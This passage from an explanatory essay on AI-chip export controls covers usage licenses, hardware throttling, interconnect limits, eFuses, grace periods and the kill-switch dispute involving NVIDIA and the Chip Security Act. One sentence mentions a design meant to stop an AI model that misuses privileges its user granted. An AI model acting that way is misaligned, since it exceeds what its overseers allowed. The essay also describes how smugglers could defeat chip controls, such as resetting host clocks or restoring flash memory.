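Commercial penalties work best on companies that want to keep buying, since a smuggler who bought through a front company has no standing with the seller to lose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join NVIDIA's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped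 its customers get approval for GPUs. Petrie suggests that owners might have to install licensing firmware to keep their warranty or their presumption of approval for future purchases.

Withdrawing updates can also backfire. If a chip's credential lapsed because its firmware was out of date, the owner cannot renew without the new firmware. Other owners would also go without updates, and customers still using their chips would be exposed to known flaws. The designer should keep supplying security fixes and withhold only repairs and new features.

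### Slowing a chip down

NVIDIA already reduces GPU performance to enforce commercial software licenses. Its virtual GPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, each of which needs a license from a license server. A virtual machine without a license starts at full capability, but its performance falls if it keeps running unlicensed and recovers when it obtains a license. Each license is a lease that the machine renews, so a brief server failure does not reduce performance. Customers can run the license server on their own network.

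The penalty grows gradually and is easy to reverse, which is close to what an exporter would want for innocent lapses. But the system exists to make companies pay for software, and most of its customers don't want to break it. A smuggler could also run the physical GPU without the virtual GPU software.

A harder limit would have to be in the chip's circuits. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July, tested ways to restrict a GPU's memory system while it runs. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, and reduced one resource at a time to as little as an eighth of its normal level. The effect depended on what the chip was doing:

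- **Reading a prompt.** Shrinking the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the GPU's cores share, cut performance by up to 80%.
- **Writing a reply.** Shrinking the cache had almost no effect, because this stage reuses little data. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut performance by 80%.

In the simulations, a slower cache barely affected the first stage, reading the prompt, because the chip can do other work while it waits. A regulator that wanted to slow both stages would therefore need at least two controls. Training involves large matrix multiplications, so it would probably behave more like reading a prompt, but the simulations focused on running finished models.

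The circuits would be small. Ma and Forzani estimate that they would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than 50 microseconds at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Designers would still have to build the circuits into new chips. Firmware might be able to lower the clock frequency of chips already sold, since GPUs normally have the necessary controls, but this would slow every kind of work.

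A chip slowed by 80% is still useful to a smuggler, since 8,000 diverted chips would do the work of 1,600 running at full speed. The slowdown may be enough to make smuggling unprofitable, especially as the slowed chips would take up power and space that faster ones could have used, but it would not stop a government that wanted computing power at any price.

Ma and Forzani address a different danger, an AI model that misuses the privileges its user gave it. In their design, a trusted authority could send the chip a cryptographically verified signal to slow down. They acknowledge that an adversary might try to block the signal. The new owner of a smuggled chip could do this easily by unplugging the network cable. An exporter would do better with a chip that is slow by default and runs fast only with a current license, because blocking messages would then not help the smuggler.

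### Limiting connections between chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests another partial restriction: limiting how many other chips a lapsed chip can connect to. Training a leading AI model requires many chips that exchange data at high speed. If the chips encrypted these connections, their firmware could enforce the limit. A lapsed chip could still run a small model for a hospital but could not take part in a large training run.

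If each chip checked its neighbours' credentials before connecting, a cluster of chips with current credentials would exclude a lapsed chip. But in a cluster made up entirely of smuggled chips, the credentials would all carry the same old date, so the owner could set the host computers' clocks to match and every chip would accept its neighbours' credentials. To detect the lapse, the chips would need some measure of time or use that the owner can't reset.

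### How a usage license halts a chip

Petrie's usage licenses solve this problem by counting clock cycles. Each license is a small signed file with three main fields: the chip's ID, the license's ID, and the number of cycles it allows.

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. This stops an owner from loading firmware without the license check.
2. The chip looks in its memory for a license. It confirms that the chip ID matches its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used, and that the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative.
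3. It checks the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware. The manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects this key from replacement.
4. If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no license and refuses to compute.
5. If every check succeeds, the chip records the license ID in secure memory so that nobody can use the license again. It adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
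6. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a chip would use up Petrie's sample license of 10¹⁵ cycles in

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds

or 6.8 days. If the smuggled server had needed such licenses and held none in reserve, it would have halted within a week of opening its last one, whether or not a verifier ever contacted it.

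The design is harder to evade than a remote off switch because the regulator does not have to send a command to stop the chip. But unused licenses need not expire, so a server could spend six weeks in a shipping container and still start on arrival.

Petrie thinks developers could produce a basic version in about three months and a sturdier one in six. He expects it to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the firmware does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Based on NVIDIA's published description, one H100 model appears to have the essential security features, though it is unclear how much secure memory is free.

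The weak points are mostly in the firmware and the physical chip. If the manufacturer released a signed firmware version with a flaw in the license check, owners who had not updated past it could use that version indefinitely. Chips already sold would have to install the licensing firmware and then permanently block older versions. An owner planning to sell to a smuggler would have a strong reason to avoid both steps. Attackers might also tamper with the meter's wiring or disable the halt. Petrie hopes such attacks would need costly equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

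### Why a chip can't simply check the date

Unlike a verifier, a chip that checks its own license has no reliable clock. It usually gets the date from its host computer, which the owner controls. A smuggler could set that computer to a date before the license expires and keep it there.

A clock inside the chip would need power while the server was off, and protection from anyone trying to stop or reset it. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that hardware controls might use. A chip without these components can count cycles or request a fresh message from the regulator.

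Counting cycles limits how much an owner can use a chip, but not how long the license lasts. An owner who halves the clock speed doubles the life of a license to 13.6 days, but gets no more computation from it. The chip can also use the count to estimate the earliest possible date. If a chip can't exceed f cycles a second and has counted c cycles since a moment the regulator certified, at least c/f seconds must have passed. A chip with a top speed of two billion cycles a second would need at least 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days, to count 10¹⁵ cycles. It could then refuse neighbours whose credentials had expired by the estimated date. But the estimate falls behind if the owner slows the clock, and stops advancing when the power is off.

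The second approach needs no memory of past licenses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs it at once if the chip is in good standing. The chip checks the nonce in the signed reply, then enables a set amount of computation. A smuggled chip would fail at its first restart after the regulator stopped signing its requests.

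Requiring chips to send a request at every start would be awkward for large or isolated sites. A building with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 signed replies after a power cut. If the cluster had no internet connection and it took four days to carry the requests out and the replies back by memory stick, the whole building would be idle for that time. Stored licenses would let it restart immediately.

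### The limit of one-time fuses

Stored licenses depend on a record that the owner can't rewrite. If the chip kept its list of used license IDs in ordinary flash memory, the owner could save a copy of the memory before using a license and restore it afterwards to use the license again. Signing the list would not help, because the old copy would also have a valid signature.

Petrie therefore proposes eFuses, which are fuses inside the chip that it can blow but never repair. Chips already use them to record the oldest firmware version they may run. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Because a blown fuse can't be reset, the fuses can't work like an ordinary binary counter, which has to change some digits from 1 back to 0 as it counts up. In the simplest arrangement, each license uses one fuse.

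With 100 spare fuses and licenses of 6.8 days, a chip could run for about 22 months. With 40, it would last nine months. The regulator can stretch the supply by issuing larger licenses, but these weaken its control:

| Spare fuses | License needed for five years of continuous use | Longest run after licenses stop, with one in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 days | 91 days |
| 100 | 18 days | 37 days |
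| 300 | 6 days | 12 days |

These figures assume that the chip never restarts. In Petrie's basic design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remained on its current license, because the meter is in ordinary memory. A chip that restarted every three days would use 100 fuses in 300 days, however large its licenses were. Saving the meter would require secure memory that the chip can write to many times, which would make the fuses unnecessary. Existing chips with few spare fuses may have no practical choice but to request a fresh reply at each start. Designers of new chips could include secure, rewritable memory instead.

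### When the owner has done nothing wrong

Most lapses will probably have innocent causes. An issuer's service can fail, as Let's Encrypt's did in May 2026, and owners can misconfigure their software. An expired certificate higher up the chain is more serious, because one oversight can disable everyone's chips at once and individual owners can't fix it.

On 6 December 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost data service for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied equipment to the network, traced the failure to an expired certificate in its software. Networks in other countries that ran the same software also failed. The certificate had nothing to do with whether any particular customer should have service, and O2 had to wait for Ericsson to fix the problem.

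Firefox had a similar failure in May 2019, when a certificate that Mozilla used to sign browser add-ons expired. Browsers then disabled add-ons that nobody had changed. Firefox checked add-ons about once a day, at different times for different users, so the failure spread over hours. Mozilla issued a new certificate for the same key and delivered it through a separate update channel that still worked.

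An issuer of chip credentials could cause the same kind of failure. If the certificate for the issuer's own key expired, verifiers would reject every chip's credential, even current ones, and renewing those credentials would not help. The issuer needs several people to watch the certificate's expiry date, and a way to distribute a replacement that does not depend on the old certificate. Staggered checks, as in Firefox, would give the issuer some warning before every customer was affected.

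Petrie's chips would avoid this fault because they do not check dates. The regulator's key is in the firmware and stays valid until an update replaces it. However, a long outage would be worse for them, because a chip without a license does not work at all, while a chip with an expired credential can still work for anyone willing to accept the credential.

During sanctions or war, the issuer may deliberately stop renewing credentials or may be unable to continue. Suppose a government imposes sanctions on a country that has bought 50,000 chips under valid authorizations. If the issuer has to stop serving that country, the chips lose their credentials within a week. If the chips also need usage licenses, hospitals and universities there could lose their computing power within two weeks, although none of them has diverted any chips. Petrie considers the ability to cut off many chips at once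 useful in an emergency, since a regulator that discovered a dangerous AI capability could delay licenses widely. An importing country might see that ability as a reason not to buy the chips.

A war could also cut the country's internet links, which would stop online renewals even if the issuer had not refused them. Licenses or activation codes could still arrive by memory stick or satellite if somebody had arranged this in advance. In case diplomatic relations break down, the export agreement could state the grounds on which the issuer may refuse renewals to a whole country, and give essential services a longer reserve of licenses. But an exporting government would be unlikely to honor such an agreement with a country it was at war with.

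### Failing open, failing closed and grace periods

A system fails open if it keeps working when a check can't be completed, and fails closed if it stops. Expiring credentials and usage licenses fail closed, so an outage can harm honest owners.

The harm a renewal failure does depends on what the chip loses. Suppose an outage leaves a million honest chips without renewal for three days after their current permission runs out. If the chips only fail attestation, customers who need it lose three days of service, and other work continues. If the chips halt, their owners lose three million chip-days. A permanent three-day grace period would prevent this loss, but it would also give 8,000 diverted chips another 24,000 chip-days. If every chip-day counts equally, the outage would do 125 times as much damage as the grace period. An exporter might consider a day of computing in a hostile military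 laboratory far more harmful than a lost day elsewhere. Unless large diversions were much more common than outages, it would have to be more than 100 times as harmful to close the gap.

The grace period could apply only during outages. After an outage begins, the issuer or a backup body could publish a signed notice that extends the current week's credentials by three days. Verifiers would reject expired credentials unless they had seen such a notice. An attacker who knocked the issuer offline would not automatically gain time, because someone would still have to decide to sign the notice. The extension would exclude chips that the issuer had already refused. If an outage on Sunday 21 March led to an extension of that week's credentials, the smuggled server would get no extra time, because its last credential was for the week before.

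The backup body must be able to sign when the main service is down, so it needs its own key, staff and network connection. Its key could be restricted to extensions of a few days, which would limit what a thief could do with it. Verifiers without an internet connection would need another way to receive the notice.

For usage licenses, the equivalent is a small reserve on each chip. One unopened license, for example, would cover an outage of nearly a week. Unlike a signed notice, this reserve is also available to a diverted chip.

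Different responses could begin at different times. For a chip with weekly credentials, a cautious schedule might be:

- **At expiry**, verifiers reject the chip unless the issuer has published an extension.
- **After five days**, the issuer reports the lapse to the regulator if the owner has not explained or repaired it.
- **After two weeks**, the designer suspends repairs and new features.
- **After a month**, a chip built to slow down does so. Without a trusted clock, it would count about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles from its last renewal.

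A halt would come last, and only after a person had reviewed the case. With usage licenses, the regulator would have to keep sending small licenses during the review, because the chip would stop without them. The schedule favours honest owners, but it would also give a smuggler a month of full-speed computing. If the issuer had strong evidence of diversion, such as a customs seizure or a failed inspection, it could skip the earlier steps.

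### The dispute over disabling chips

The dispute over "kill switches" became serious in 2025. Representative Bill Foster proposed what TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes as mandatory location checks and boot restrictions for AI chips, which would not start up without the proper license. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, focused on tracking, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relays a report that it left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

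PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The summons came after the United States lifted restrictions on the chip. NVIDIA denied that there was a backdoor.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both governments in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in way to disable GPUs would help hackers, create a single point of failure and damage trust in American technology. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote for the buyer's parking brake. It adds that GPUs operate in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where an unexpected halt could be dangerous.

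Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and government access undermined users' confidence. The parallel with usage licenses is only partial, because a license gives the regulator no access to the owner's data. But both designs put the same government-required mechanism in every device, so one flaw could affect them all.

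Some of NVIDIA's other objections also apply less well to Petrie's design. A usage license is not secret, and there is no remote off command for a hacker to steal. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep forbidden chips running but could not stop legitimate ones. The objection about a single point of failure is stronger, because an attacker could halt an enormous number of chips by disabling the regulator's service for long enough or by finding a flaw that emptied the meters. A reserve of licenses reduces the danger from an outage, but only careful testing can reduce the danger from a flaw.

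The medical scanner example is a weaker argument against the Act, because Huizenga's version would not direct the government to require security mechanisms for chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres. But a hospital that ran its diagnostic software on rented data-centre GPUs would still have reason to worry about a halt.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that if a government could switch off chips diverted to a forbidden country, it might not have to restrict sales to the third countries through which smugglers operate. Martin reports that new US rules impose such restrictions, requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of their higher risk of diversion. The executive at International Computer Concepts complained that honest customers there, who had already passed background checks, now face another layer of compliance.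 Some of these customers might accept chips that need a weekly license in return for faster approval. Others would refuse to build a business on hardware that a foreign government could stop.

Researchers who propose international agreements on AI are also divided. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Five include limits on how quickly chips can exchange data, four include kill switches and three include firmware licenses like Petrie's. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves rely on a simpler last resort, cutting power to a whole monitored facility. This needs no mechanism in the chip, but somebody has to know where the chip is, and an exporter doesn't know where a smuggled server is.

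### What the Chip Security Act says about kill switches

Congress appears to have moved towards NVIDIA's position. Under a rule of construction in Huizenga's text of June 2026, nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The rule also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

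This clause would not affect attestation credentials, because a chip computes as before after its credential expires. It would cover usage licenses and deliberate slowing, which are both designed to hinder the chip. Withdrawing software updates is harder to classify, because the chip keeps its current abilities but may be unable to run newer programs.

The clause states only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch; it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one. Elsewhere, the text would require the Secretary to study ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips, and would then allow the Secretary to require enhanced mechanisms. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law. A future Secretary might argue that these provisions allow usage licenses as a condition of export. NVIDIA could reply that Congress would hardly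 have named kill switches if it had meant to leave the choice open. The text would also require the Secretary to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk when developing enhanced requirements, which would strengthen NVIDIA's case.

The final wording could still differ, though Faisal's summary of the Act mentions nothing that would disable a chip.

NVIDIA has accepted more monitoring of its customers' chips, but no control over them. When it announced the software behind Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA stressed that the software could read data from GPUs but not modify them. Foster's account of his private talks with the company, relayed by Newsroom America, concerns whether tracking is feasible, not whether chips should halt. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called even the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

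In its post, NVIDIA leaves room for one kind of lock by distinguishing a hardware kill switch from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that lets people erase a lost phone. A data-centre operator might welcome a similar feature that made stolen servers useless, since thieves would then have little reason to steal the chips. The operator would hold the signing key for the licenses. But this would not have stopped the sale in the example, because the operator sold the server himself and could have handed over the key with it.
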